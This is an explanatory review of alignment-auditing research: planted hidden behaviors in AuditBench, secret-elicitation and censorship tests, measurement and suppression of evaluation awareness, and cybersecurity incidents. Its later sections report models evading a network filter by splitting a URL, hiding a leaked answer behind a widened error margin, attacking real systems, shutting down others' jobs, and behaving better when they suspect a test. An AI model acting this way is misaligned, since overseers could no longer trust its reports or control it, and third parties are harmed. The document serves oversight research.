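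Later work gives another reason not to rank methods by the results of these games. *How to Train Your Model Organism* describes an AI auditor that received three white-box tools in addition to black-box access. All three helped it find a planted racial bias, but steering made its answers about age bias worse by 0.21 points on a five-point scale.

The first game had four teams and the other two had one blue team or auditor each, too few for any of the three to give a reliable success rate. Repeating the games with the same people would not help, because they now know the answers. *AuditBench* (2026) lists this problem and the need to find available auditors as limitations of human games, and uses AI agents that can repeat the same audit many times.

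## Automated auditors given one tool at a time

A language-model agent doesn't remember its previous audits, so researchers can have it audit the same model many times, change one tool, and compare its success rates. The difference measures what the tool adds, at least for that agent. Another reason to automate audits, given by Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, is that audits like the one Anthropic made of Claude Opus 4 before its release take a great deal of researchers' time.

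### How AuditBench works

*AuditBench* uses this method on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular contexts, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or hiding messages about AI welfare in the output when the model classifies its task as producing synthetic data.

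The researchers planted every behavior in two ways. Transcript training used 3,000 conversations that show the behavior and 3,000 ordinary ones. Document training used 40,000 made-up documents about tests in which researchers had seen the model behave this way.

When asked about their planted behavior, the transcript-trained models in the first release of *AuditBench* confessed on about 9 percent of test prompts and the document-trained ones on about 51 percent. To reduce these confessions, the researchers had one model extract them and another rewrite the answers without them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model with the planted behavior to imitate the rewritten answers. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) also trains it to avoid the original confessions, which lowered the rates to about 1 and 2 percent. Fourteen behaviors, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against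 confession give 56 models.

The auditor is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can always chat with the audited model over several turns and add instructions. In 12 of the 13 settings, it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must name ten possible behaviors, and it succeeds if another language model judges that any of them matches the planted one. The researchers ran each setting 16 times on every audited model, for a total of 896 audits per setting.

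This scoring is lenient, since an audit can succeed even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. Every model in the collection has a planted behavior, so the scoring also can't measure false alarms, which were the main weakness of the human team in the sandbagging game. The 896 audits cover only 14 behaviors, with 64 audits each, so a tool that let the auditor always find one behavior it had never found before would raise the overall rate by 7 points.

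### Which tools helped

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Plain-text continuation, many varied prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, many varied prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer, many varied prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques, one prompt at a time | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
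| Summaries of 50 Petri transcripts | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools use techniques from the first auditing game, including plain-text continuation, in which the text has none of the formatting that marks a conversation. The techniques helped when a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at once, ran them all on the model being audited, and returned the results, but none helped when the agent had to write each prompt itself.

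White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and then with SFT. On these, success averaged 46.9 percent across the five white-box tools, compared with 40.2 percent for chat alone. On transcript-trained models with SFT, success stayed at about 34 percent. On models with KTO, the white-box tools averaged 3.5 to 3.8 points below chat.

The black-box gains also depended on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Plain-text continuation succeeded in 86.6 percent of runs on document-trained models with SFT and 82.6 percent on those with KTO. Since the four groups contain equal numbers of models, its overall rate of 58.0 percent implies a rate of about 31 percent on transcript-trained models. A model trained on thousands of documents about its behavior may well produce similar text when it continues a passage. On the hardest models, which had transcript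 training and KTO, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

A tool can also help with some models even if it lowers average success. Petri's summaries lowered overall success slightly, but they helped the agent recognize a model that defers to users even when the users are wrong. The agent succeeded in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 17 by chat alone. For a model that withholds information to protect animals, the summaries cut success from 60 runs to 37. An auditor with time for more than one run could use Petri in only some of them.

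### Two behaviors and what found them

One of the planted behaviors is skepticism toward AI regulation, which appears when a conversation turns to specific laws. On the model with document training and SFT, the auditing agent identified this behavior in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. It identified the behavior in 8 of 16 runs when given a list of the SAE features most active on 50 general questions. Some of those features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked the model about AI policy. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, 15 with varied answer openings, and 15 with varied plain-text prompts.

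Internal evidence changed the outcome here, but an auditor without it could have done at least as well. The result may also overstate how well the tools work, because the researchers had tuned them on 12 of the 56 models, including this one.

In another behavior, selective optimism, the model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. Auditors rarely found this through chat, and no white-box tool helped. Three of the five white-box tools read activations from general questions that did not involve an Anthropic researcher, so those activations may have shown no sign of the behavior.

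The successful method was to have the model write the user's side of many conversations. The model generated users who said they worked at Anthropic, much like those in its training data. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies and found the favoritism. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one, both with SFT. The researchers had not tuned their tools on these models. However, the method relied on the model having learned what kind of user triggers the behavior, and a bias that arose by accident might not be linked to a typical user in this way.

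### Why good evidence often failed to help

The researchers also tested each tool without an agent. They ran it on fixed prompts and asked a judge that knew the planted behavior whether the output would help an auditor find it. Tools that passed this test often helped little when an agent had to use them. *AuditBench* calls this the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent often didn't use the tool it was given. In two-thirds of the runs where it could ask the suspect model to continue plain text, it never did. With the simple version of this tool, it succeeded in only about 15 percent of runs on behaviors that it found reliably with the many-prompt version. If it used the tool in a third of those runs too, then when it did use the tool, it still failed more than half the time. When it could write the start of the suspect model's answers, it often chose words that the model would probably have written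 anyway.

Other tools distracted the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the suspect model about a third as often as agents with only chat, and in half of these runs they asked about irrelevant ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Models steered toward honesty often produced false confessions, which the agent then investigated. On the easiest models, the agent scored 5 points lower with Petri and 11 points lower with honesty steering.

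The agent also had to think of the right explanation, whereas the judge only had to recognize it. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers the tests expect. Its SAE features included ones for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The same thing happened with black-box evidence when Petri's summaries plainly described a model that grows increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent reported sycophancy.

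The success rates therefore depend on both the tool and the auditor. Claude Haiku 4.5 was never among the most capable models, and a stronger agent might use the same tools much better. The ranking of the tools could also change, because much of the best tools' advantage came from doing work that the agent did badly.

Faulty test models can also distort the results. In an earlier version of the collection, about 11 percent of the KTO training examples taught the model to write a user's message instead of its own answer, and the affected models sometimes added an invented reply from the user. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. The success rates above come from the corrected versions. Some side effects remain, including made-up facts and off-topic remarks. If an agent reports one of these, the scoring counts the report as a miss, even though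 the fault is real.

### Reading a hidden objective without the training data

In the first auditing game, every human team that succeeded had the model's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words, could replace that data. They used the same model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that does whatever it believes reward models will rate highly.

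Bricken and colleagues had found that agents could identify this objective with an SAE trained on the made-up documents that taught the model the objective, but failed with an SAE trained on other text. This suggests the successful SAE was acting as a search index for those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both an NLA and a new SAE on general text only. But the NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so it may have carried over some of that model's knowledge, as it would in a real audit.

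The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which didn't know about the published game. To win, it had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models, not just list the habits.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, the agent won 12 to 15 percent of the time with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and less than 3 percent of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, saw that the model had added chocolate, and read NLA explanations that described this as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias in general, and it didn't reliably help the agent in any setting.

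The NLA raised the agent's success rate when the agent could search all the training data. When the agent could search only the pretraining text, which included the made-up documents, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. Agents did better with this smaller collection. They expected the fault to come from later stages of training, and when they had the data from those stages, they mostly searched there. Part of the NLA's benefit with the full data may therefore have come from making up for a poor search plan.

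With a success rate of 12 to 15 percent, about six audits in seven still fail. If runs were independent, ten of them would have a 72 to 80 percent chance of producing at least one correct report, compared with at most 26 percent without the NLA. But the auditor would then have to identify the correct report. The researchers also knew from earlier work which layer to read, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the result cautiously.

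### Guessing a secret from one exchange

An agent that investigates freely may waste a good tool. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, removed most of that freedom. Their auditor is a small language model that sees one exchange and the output of one tool, and then guesses. They trained three kinds of secret-keeper:

- A model that gives hints about a secret word.
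- A model that obeys instructions written in Base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits, and never reveals what they say.
- A model that assumes the user is a man or a woman, and denies knowing.

The ordinary prompts were everyday requests, so the answers could contain clues. The direct prompts were demands for the secret, which the model usually refused. In the table, the scores for the word and the gender are percentages of correct guesses, and random guessing would score 50 for the gender. The score for the encoded instruction, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the best of five guesses matched the instruction.

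| Secret | Prompts | Exchange alone | Best black-box tool | Best white-box tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Ordinary | 42.1 | Not tested | 85.1 (tokens most similar to the activations) |
| Word | Direct | 1.1 | 7.2 (writing the user's turn) | 4.1 (logit lens) |
| Encoded instruction | Ordinary | 23.7 | Not tested | 48.8 (tokens most similar to the activations) |
| Encoded instruction | Direct | 13.4 | 96.8 (writing the user's turn) | 52.2 (tokens most similar to the activations) |
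| User's gender | Ordinary | 51.8 | Not tested | 85.4 (SAE feature descriptions) |
| User's gender | Direct | 50.5 | 97.7 (writing the user's turn) | 87.0 (SAE feature descriptions) |

Black-box tools did best in every setting where both kinds were tested. For the encoded instruction and the gender, starting the model's answer worked nearly as well as writing the user's turn. White-box tools gave large gains on ordinary prompts, but they were compared there only with reading the exchange. No single white-box tool was best throughout. SAE descriptions were excellent for gender but slightly worse than no tool for the encoded instruction on ordinary prompts.

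Almost every method failed when the auditor asked directly for the secret word. A model can refuse such a request without representing the word in its activations. Training had also strongly suppressed that one English word, which hindered the black-box methods. They worked notably better when the researchers asked for it in another language.

The researchers also gave the auditor readings from the original model, which had no secret. On the word task, these readings lowered its success rate from 42.1 percent to between 8.9 and 29.9 percent, depending on the tool, so an auditor that can't tell when readings are irrelevant may do better without them.

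In an earlier draft, white-box tools looked much stronger on the word task. Cywiński and colleagues attribute this to narrow training, which filled the activations with the secret. For the revised version, they mixed ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training data.

### Concealment that nobody planted for a test

Models from Chinese developers offer a case of concealment that arose in ordinary development. When asked about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, they often refuse or state falsehoods but sometimes answer correctly, so they must have the knowledge. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 test questions on such subjects and listed more than 1,500 facts that truthful answers might include. They tested two Qwen3 models, with 32 billion and 8 billion parameters.

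Writing the user's turn, the most successful method in the previous experiment, made the answers less honest than simply asking. Three other methods worked best:

- Plain-text continuation, with a prompt that contrasted a censored AI with an unbiased one.
- Filling the conversation with 16 earlier questions and truthful answers.
- Fine-tuning on examples of honesty about unrelated matters.

The smaller model revealed 26 percent of the facts before this fine-tuning and 73 percent after, over ten answers to each question. The training data contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the facts must have come from the model itself.

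The first two methods also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. Part of their effect seems to come from disrupting the concealment, since even adding unrelated chat to the conversation made answers more honest. No method removed all the falsehoods. The researchers also tried an SAE and took care that it couldn't simply serve as a search tool for Chinese subjects. Most of its features only reflected the words in the text, and they found no evidence that it helped.

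White-box methods compared better with black-box ones when the task was detecting lies. Casademunt and colleagues trained linear probes on true statements about unrelated topics, each following a user's request for either accurate or inaccurate information. These probes recognized false answers nearly as well as the best black-box method on the smaller Qwen model, and somewhat less well on the larger one. The black-box method showed the censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate. This came close to the accuracy of an uncensored model. The probes took less computation because the model didn't have to write anything more.

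The test was probably easier than many real cases. The researchers preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, and for lie detection they left out answers that were hard to label as true or false.

### Predicting what an edit to the prompt will do

An auditor may also want to know why a model did something strange when nobody is hiding anything. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a program called CHIVE that finds such behavior and looks for its cause by editing prompts. It works as follows:

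1. Collect 30 answers from the model to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 look for unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30 percent of the answers to a prompt.
3. Have the same model run about 10 to 15 experiments on each case. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how often the behavior recurs.
4. Have a judge check how well the experiments support the explanation.

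In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers because of the names of the function's inputs. The code called them "max" and "min", although "max" didn't set the maximum. When the program renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers.

Karvonen and colleagues then used these experiments to test interpretability tools. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, reads a transcript and a proposed edit and estimates the probability that the edit changes the behavior. An edit counts as changing the behavior if it moved the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if it moved the frequency by 15 points or less. The researchers dropped edits in between. The predictor gets either the transcript alone or the transcript and one of three tools, which it can use up to five times.

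The tools could only read activations, because a predictor that could edit the prompt would run the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict, and steering or patching would come close to that. The test therefore excludes the interventions that provide the best causal evidence from internal inspection.

The table shows results for 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma's prompts. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means perfectly separating the edits that matter from those that don't.

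| Predictor | Transcript alone | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for a second audited model, Qwen3 8B. More tool calls didn't help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings.

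The tools did change between 8 and 16 percent of the predictor's answers, but mostly toward "no effect." With the NLA, its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on edits that mattered and rose from 74 to 81 percent on those that didn't.

In one earlier run, Gemma was asked for a small model to power a chatbot and recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA's explanations showed no sign that Gemma distinguished models that write text from those that don't, so the predictor lowered its estimate of the chance that the edit would have an effect from 0.50 to 0.25. The edit had no effect, so the predictor was right to lower its estimate.

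In the other case, a user asked about the goals of people who stream on Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's explanations were about famous streamers, and xQc is one. The predictor therefore concluded, wrongly this time, that changing the default wouldn't matter, and it lowered its estimate from 0.56 to 0.32.

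The NLA's text usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behavior, but it stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 edits that mattered. Weaker hints of a connection were common, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the transcript.

### Why this fits with successes on planted flaws

A planted secret often shows up in the activations as something unrelated to the task. If a model represents reward-model bias while writing a recipe, an auditor can notice this without knowing what caused what. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is already visible in the prompt. The predictor needs to know which of the prompt's many details mattered, and the tools rarely provided that information.

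The choice of cases also favored reading the transcript. The researchers kept only behaviors with concrete causes that a prompt edit could reveal, which excludes, for example, a model's unspoken belief that it is being tested. There may be no clean edit that would reveal such a belief, so the negative result is a reason for caution about the tools but not a direct test of them. The highest score a read-only predictor could reach is also unknown.

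It is unclear whether the connection is missing from the activations or the tools fail to read it. For at least one kind of influence, the NLA missed information that was there. In Sood's tests with survey questions, a probe could detect from the activations whether social pressure had changed an answer, but the NLA's text didn't reveal it.

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that auditors who already have a specific behavior to explain need much help from NLAs to think of explanations that other methods can test, though supporters often recommend NLAs for this. They took four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause, described only the behavior to two older Claude models, and asked for guesses. The published cause was among the first three guesses in 60 to 100 percent of attempts. Choosing between plausible guesses was harder, and an auditor who can run the edit should do that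 first.

Asking the model about itself doesn't avoid the problem. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own behavior, and their predictions improved considerably. But another model trained on the same records predicted the changes just as well, so there was no sign that the models used private knowledge of their own workings.

The following table lists the main failures in this and earlier experiments, with the methods that caught or missed each one. Most rows rest on one experiment, so they don't give general success rates. The table has no row for a model that behaves well only when it notices a test, because none of these experiments planted that flaw.

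| Failure | Caught by | Missed by, or no gain from |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal that matches the right one in training (CoinRun) | Moving the coin or making it invisible | Ordinary levels |
| Secret trigger for harmful answers | Monitoring activations along the main directions of the weight change, once someone used the trigger | A black-box detector, in most cases |
| Underperformance on many tests | Training on one correct demonstration; probes gave a correct sign | Reading transcripts; varying the prompt |
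| Open sabotage | Reading the highest-scoring transcripts | Average scores, for two of three saboteurs |
| Secret loyalty to one party | Black-box techniques, occasionally, once auditors knew the party | The same techniques without that knowledge |
| Aim of pleasing reward models | Searching the training data; an NLA, in 12–15% of runs | Chat alone, almost always; an SAE trained on general text |
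| Opposition to AI regulation | Varied answer openings or plain-text prompts; activation oracles; an SAE, in half the runs | Chat alone, in 15 of 16 runs |
| Selective optimism | Having the model write many users' messages | Chat alone, usually; all white-box tools |
| Hidden assumption about the user's gender | Starting the answer or writing the user's turn; SAE descriptions, somewhat less often | Reading a single exchange; in the earlier experiment by Kempf and colleagues, comparing two models' ordinary answers |
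| Censored facts | Plain-text continuation; truthful examples; honesty fine-tuning | Writing the user's turn; an SAE |
| Odd behavior caused by a detail of the prompt | Editing the prompt and running it again | Activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs |

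## Frontier-model audits in which internal evidence changed the reading of behavior

When a developer audits a model before release, nobody has planted a flaw in it, so auditors can't check what inspection finds against a known answer. Internal evidence can still change how much weight they give a behavior. The main example is evaluation awareness. If a model refuses a dangerous request because it treats the situation as a test, the refusal is poor evidence of what it would do for a real user. If the model's written output never reveals this, someone who reads only the transcript won't know to discount the refusal.

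Using their natural-language autoencoder (NLA), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had unspoken awareness of being tested in 16 percent of tests of destructive coding and 26 percent of problems from SWE-bench, a standard set of software repair tasks, but in under 1 percent of real use. Because nobody can directly observe whether a model thinks it is being tested, they checked the readings by rewriting inputs to look more realistic. The measured awareness fell, as expected. This supports comparisons between kinds of input more than it supports the exact rates, because an NLA might respond to artificial-looking text whether or not the model uses that information.

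### Measuring unspoken awareness

Developers describe their audits in system cards, reports that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview explains how researchers measured the model's awareness of being tested in an automated audit, in which another model put it through invented situations. They first removed transcripts whose scenario or instructions mentioned testing. They then took the activations at the token that opens each of the model's turns, where the model often stores information about its coming answer. An activation verbalizer, the part of an NLA that puts activations into words, described them, and a language model judged whether each description referred to a test.

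By this measure, 7.6 percent of turns showed awareness of being tested, most of it unspoken, and another 9.4 percent were unclear. The published figure of about 29 percent is higher because it is the share of conversations, each of which has many turns. A majority of whole investigations, which can contain several conversations, showed some awareness, partly because the investigating model sometimes discussed the test openly near the end. In 465 transcripts of real coding work inside Anthropic, with about 2,700 turns, the researchers found unspoken awareness in only seven turns.

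In one test, the model played a shopping assistant for an illegal marketplace, and a user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. It refused, citing the dangers of nuclear proliferation in its written reasoning. The verbalizer, however, described the exchange as a safety evaluation. The model might have refused a real request too, but the transcript alone gave no reason to question whether it would.

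Anthropic considered a 29 percent rate of unspoken awareness low enough, together with other evidence, for a reasonably complete understanding of the model's behavior in unusual cases. But awareness was especially common in scenarios about shutdown, high-stakes autonomy and the discovery of wrongdoing. Auditors most need tests for these situations because real examples are rare. The other 71 percent of conversations may come mostly from lower-stakes situations.

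Later work made measurements of test awareness look less certain. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (2026) compares three methods: NLA descriptions of 300 tokens per transcript, probes for awareness, and a follow-up question asking the model how likely it was that the transcript came from a test. All three distinguished audits from real use, but they agreed only weakly about which audits looked like tests to the model. The probes gave scenarios built from real coding sessions about the same scores as the real sessions, while the other two methods found much more awareness in the built scenarios. The methods may capture different kinds of awareness, or some may be unreliable.

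More realistic tests may help only up to a point. Anthropic had a model rate how suspicious each scenario was, and every measure of awareness rose with the rating. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly finds that awareness in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, depends more on how plausible the task is than on how realistic the scenario looks. An offer of weapons-grade uranium would seem implausible even if it were real. A model's suspicion during a test matters less if the model would also suspect a test in the real situation, but Anthropic has no comparable high-stakes transcripts from real use to check this.

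### Suppressing the awareness and repeating the tests

Measuring a model's awareness that it is being tested does not show whether that awareness affects its behavior. To find out, researchers suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and rerun the behavioral tests. Anthropic has done this for a series of models since Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, including Opus 4.6, and has generally found that misbehavior increases modestly.

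For Mythos Preview, the researchers used the concepts of being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. For each, they recorded the model's activations on prompts that described the concept and on similar prompts that did not, and subtracted one from the other to get a direction. They then steered the model away from that direction at every layer while the audit ran. As controls, they used directions from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Any disturbance to the activations might change behavior, so suppressing awareness has to have a larger effect than the controls.

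Anthropic reports that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested made it mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. The largest increase was in cooperation with human misuse. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10, and power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with its awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. The experiment used an early version of Mythos Preview, so it is indirect evidence about the final version.

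The Mythos 5 experiment used five control directions and 200 scenarios, chosen to include many in which the model tended to mention tests. Suppressing each of the three awareness directions was expected to make the model mention tests less often and misbehave more. Only the direction for behaving differently when observed clearly had both effects. With it suppressed, the model was more willing, for example, to accept claims of authorization it could not verify and to bypass approval steps. Suppressing the monitoring direction increased misbehavior without significantly reducing mentions of tests, and the effects of suppressing the third were no larger than the noise among the controls.

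Anthropic reports that the controls affected misbehavior about as much as the clearest awareness direction did, or less. If an unrelated direction can have a similar effect, the increase in misbehavior alone is weak evidence that the model had been behaving well because of the test. The fall in mentions of tests is better evidence, because the controls did not consistently reduce those mentions.

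A small effect is ambiguous too, because awareness may matter little or the suppression may have left most of it in place. The researchers steered Mythos 5 at a tenth of the strength they used for Mythos Preview, measured on the same scale, to avoid degrading Mythos 5's output. An auditor who sees little change should therefore check how much awareness remains before concluding that the model behaves the same in and out of tests.

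Unexpectedly, in the transcripts with the largest changes, the model often still identified a concern in its written reasoning but then proceeded anyway or left the concern out of its answer. Anthropic suggests that awareness of being tested may contribute more to acting on a concern than to noticing it. A test that only checks whether a model recognizes a danger would miss a failure to act on it.

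A related experiment, on another version of Mythos 5 during training, gave clearer results about less serious behavior, mostly habits of presentation. The model's activations often represented the program that would grade its work, usually without any mention in the text. Steering against this representation lowered the model's reward and made it less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, praise its own conduct or declare that it had followed instructions. The representation was much less common in coding transcripts from real use inside the company, so some habits the model shows in training may depend partly on its expecting a grade.

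### What changed the verdict

The two suppression experiments changed the interpretation of some good behavior, but neither led Anthropic to reverse its overall judgment. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as very low for Mythos Preview, though higher than for earlier models. It corrected the risk rating in the Mythos 5 card's summary from "low" to "very low" on June 25 to match the detailed assessment (Anthropic, 2026).

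In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low. Recently disclosed incidents outside the planned tests had increased its uncertainty.

Suppressing awareness can change how a model treats a scenario, but it cannot make up for a scenario missing from the audit, as Mythos Preview had already shown. Before allowing wide internal use of the model, Anthropic spent 24 hours on checks that included an audit with awareness suppressed. Anthropic found no coherent harmful goals and went ahead. Early versions then took reckless actions during internal use. In one case, the model was asked to stop one evaluation job and shut down other people's as well. The audit had not reproduced the long working sessions in which such actions occurred.

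### A higher rate for Mythos 5.2, and one measure of its effect

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a newer measure used for Claude Mythos 5.2, which was released in November 2026. An investigating model uses interpretability tools on each audit transcript, and a judge gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the interpretability readings connect awareness of a test to something the audited model chose or did. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

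These figures are not comparable with Mythos Preview's 29 percent, which counted any sign of unspoken awareness in a conversation. The newer measure requires a link between awareness and a choice, which makes it more relevant but harder for the judge to apply. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changes the model's behavior. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell whether the affected 43 percent of transcripts make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

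A behavioral test gives a partial answer without access to activations. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that offered an obvious way to cheat and added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent.

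This suggests that the newer model behaves better when it knows it is being tested, at least in that environment. peralice calls the result tentative, since the work took only a couple of days. The added line is much blunter than the clues in a normal test. Still, the experiment directly measures an effect on behavior, and any auditor who can edit a prompt can repeat it. It can't show how often the model already suspects a test when nobody mentions one. The internal measurements are meant to estimate that.

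### Actions that the model represented as wrong

Inspection can also affect how an auditor interprets bad behavior. In one audit task, Mythos 5 needed figures from a public web address, but its instructions prohibited direct internet access and a filter rejected its first attempt. It wrote that it would just see whether the network was reachable. Its next command got around the filter by assembling the address from separate fragments. Anthropic reports that the NLA described these tokens as "a deliberate partial-URL hack", so the model apparently represented the command as a way around the restriction, even though its reasoning presented it as a harmless check.

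A careful reader might have suspected this from the command alone, since there is little other reason to break up an address. The internal evidence makes an innocent explanation less likely, but it does not show that the representation caused the action, because the researchers did not intervene on the representation.

In another case, internal evidence partly cleared the model. An early version of Mythos Preview was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it ran an overly broad search that returned the answer. It submitted that answer without disclosing the leak and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. Its written reasoning was already incriminating, since it wrote that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight."

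The transcript did not show whether the search was an accident. Anthropic found no worrying SAE features active when the model wrote the search. Features for cheating and privileged information became active only after the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion became active when the model chose the margin. This supports the reading that the model found the answer by accident and then covered this up. The evidence for the accident is weaker than the evidence for the cover-up, because an SAE may lack the feature that would have shown intent.

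Two tools can also give different impressions of the same action. When a safety filter stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script, the model planned to leave a place where the user could add it later. SAE features for evasion and policy violations were active, but the verbalizer's output described the model as treating the workaround as legitimate. These readings are compatible if the model represented that it was getting around a check without representing this as wrong. An auditor who had used only the SAE might have reported deliberate wrongdoing.

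A feature's name does not show how the feature affects behavior. In one session, a feature for unsafe and risky code was active while Mythos Preview searched for passwords and other credentials. Weakening the feature reduced the searching, as expected if the feature was a cause, but strengthening it did too, because the model then recognized the task as unsafe and refused. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and its badness, so weak activation can lead the model to take the action and strong activation can stop it.

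### What transcripts and internals each contributed after real attacks

In its 2026 assessment of four cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic used several kinds of evidence on the same events. The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a secret. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

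In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, it wrote that the internet was simulated. Anthropic accepted this explanation in its first report, on July 30. The later assessment withdrew that judgment. The table shows the assessment's main evidence about Mythos 5.

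| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning during the attack | Treated what the model saw as simulated in 72% of actions and as clearly real in 1% |
| Other copies of the model, shown each result separately | Judged 79% of results to come from real systems |
| Follow-up question about real harm | Model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, or 27% if told the answer was private |
| Rerunning the decision to upload, with stronger evidence that the internet was real | Statements that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%; harmful actions stayed at about 45% |
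| NLA descriptions | "This is real" signal in 44 of 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated |
| Resemblance of activations to those before words such as "perhaps" | Raised in 11.6% of positions in sentences calling the environment simulated, against 8.2% in comparison text |

Most of the evidence that changed the interpretation was behavioral. The separate copies of the model could recognize real systems when they saw the evidence without the history of the attack. In the reruns, the model did not stop when it acknowledged that a target was real. Only an unmistakable statement that the host was live on the public internet ended its attempts to upload the package by the original route, and in 22 percent of the reruns with that statement, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

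The model also seemed to continue partly because it had already started. It stopped in 90 percent of reruns when the researchers inserted a reminder of the permitted targets right before its next action, compared with 40 percent when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the action.

The internal evidence pointed the same way but was weaker. In more than 80 percent of the actions where the model called its environment simulated, there was no NLA signal to the contrary. In the model's answers to follow-up questions, the NLA gave stable signs of rationalization in 103 of 2,430 cases, about 4 percent. Even in those cases, the NLA may only have described the text, because the answers were arguments for continuing. Anthropic considers the internal results inconclusive on their own. They make it somewhat less likely that the model was sincerely mistaken throughout.

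The researchers trusted written reasoning and follow-up answers most because they had more experience interpreting them. However, the error in the July report came from taking written reasoning at face value. The most convincing results came from changing one thing and observing what the model did. This method does not depend on the model's reasoning being honest or its activations being translated correctly.

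In the incident with Claude Opus 4.7, reruns with added information were enough to show, without internal inspection, that the model had recognized a real target but assumed it had permission. The model had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and it had written that the website was real. Adding a record of the company's registration hardly affected its behavior. But adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of reruns in which it acted against the site from about 69 to 23 percent, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

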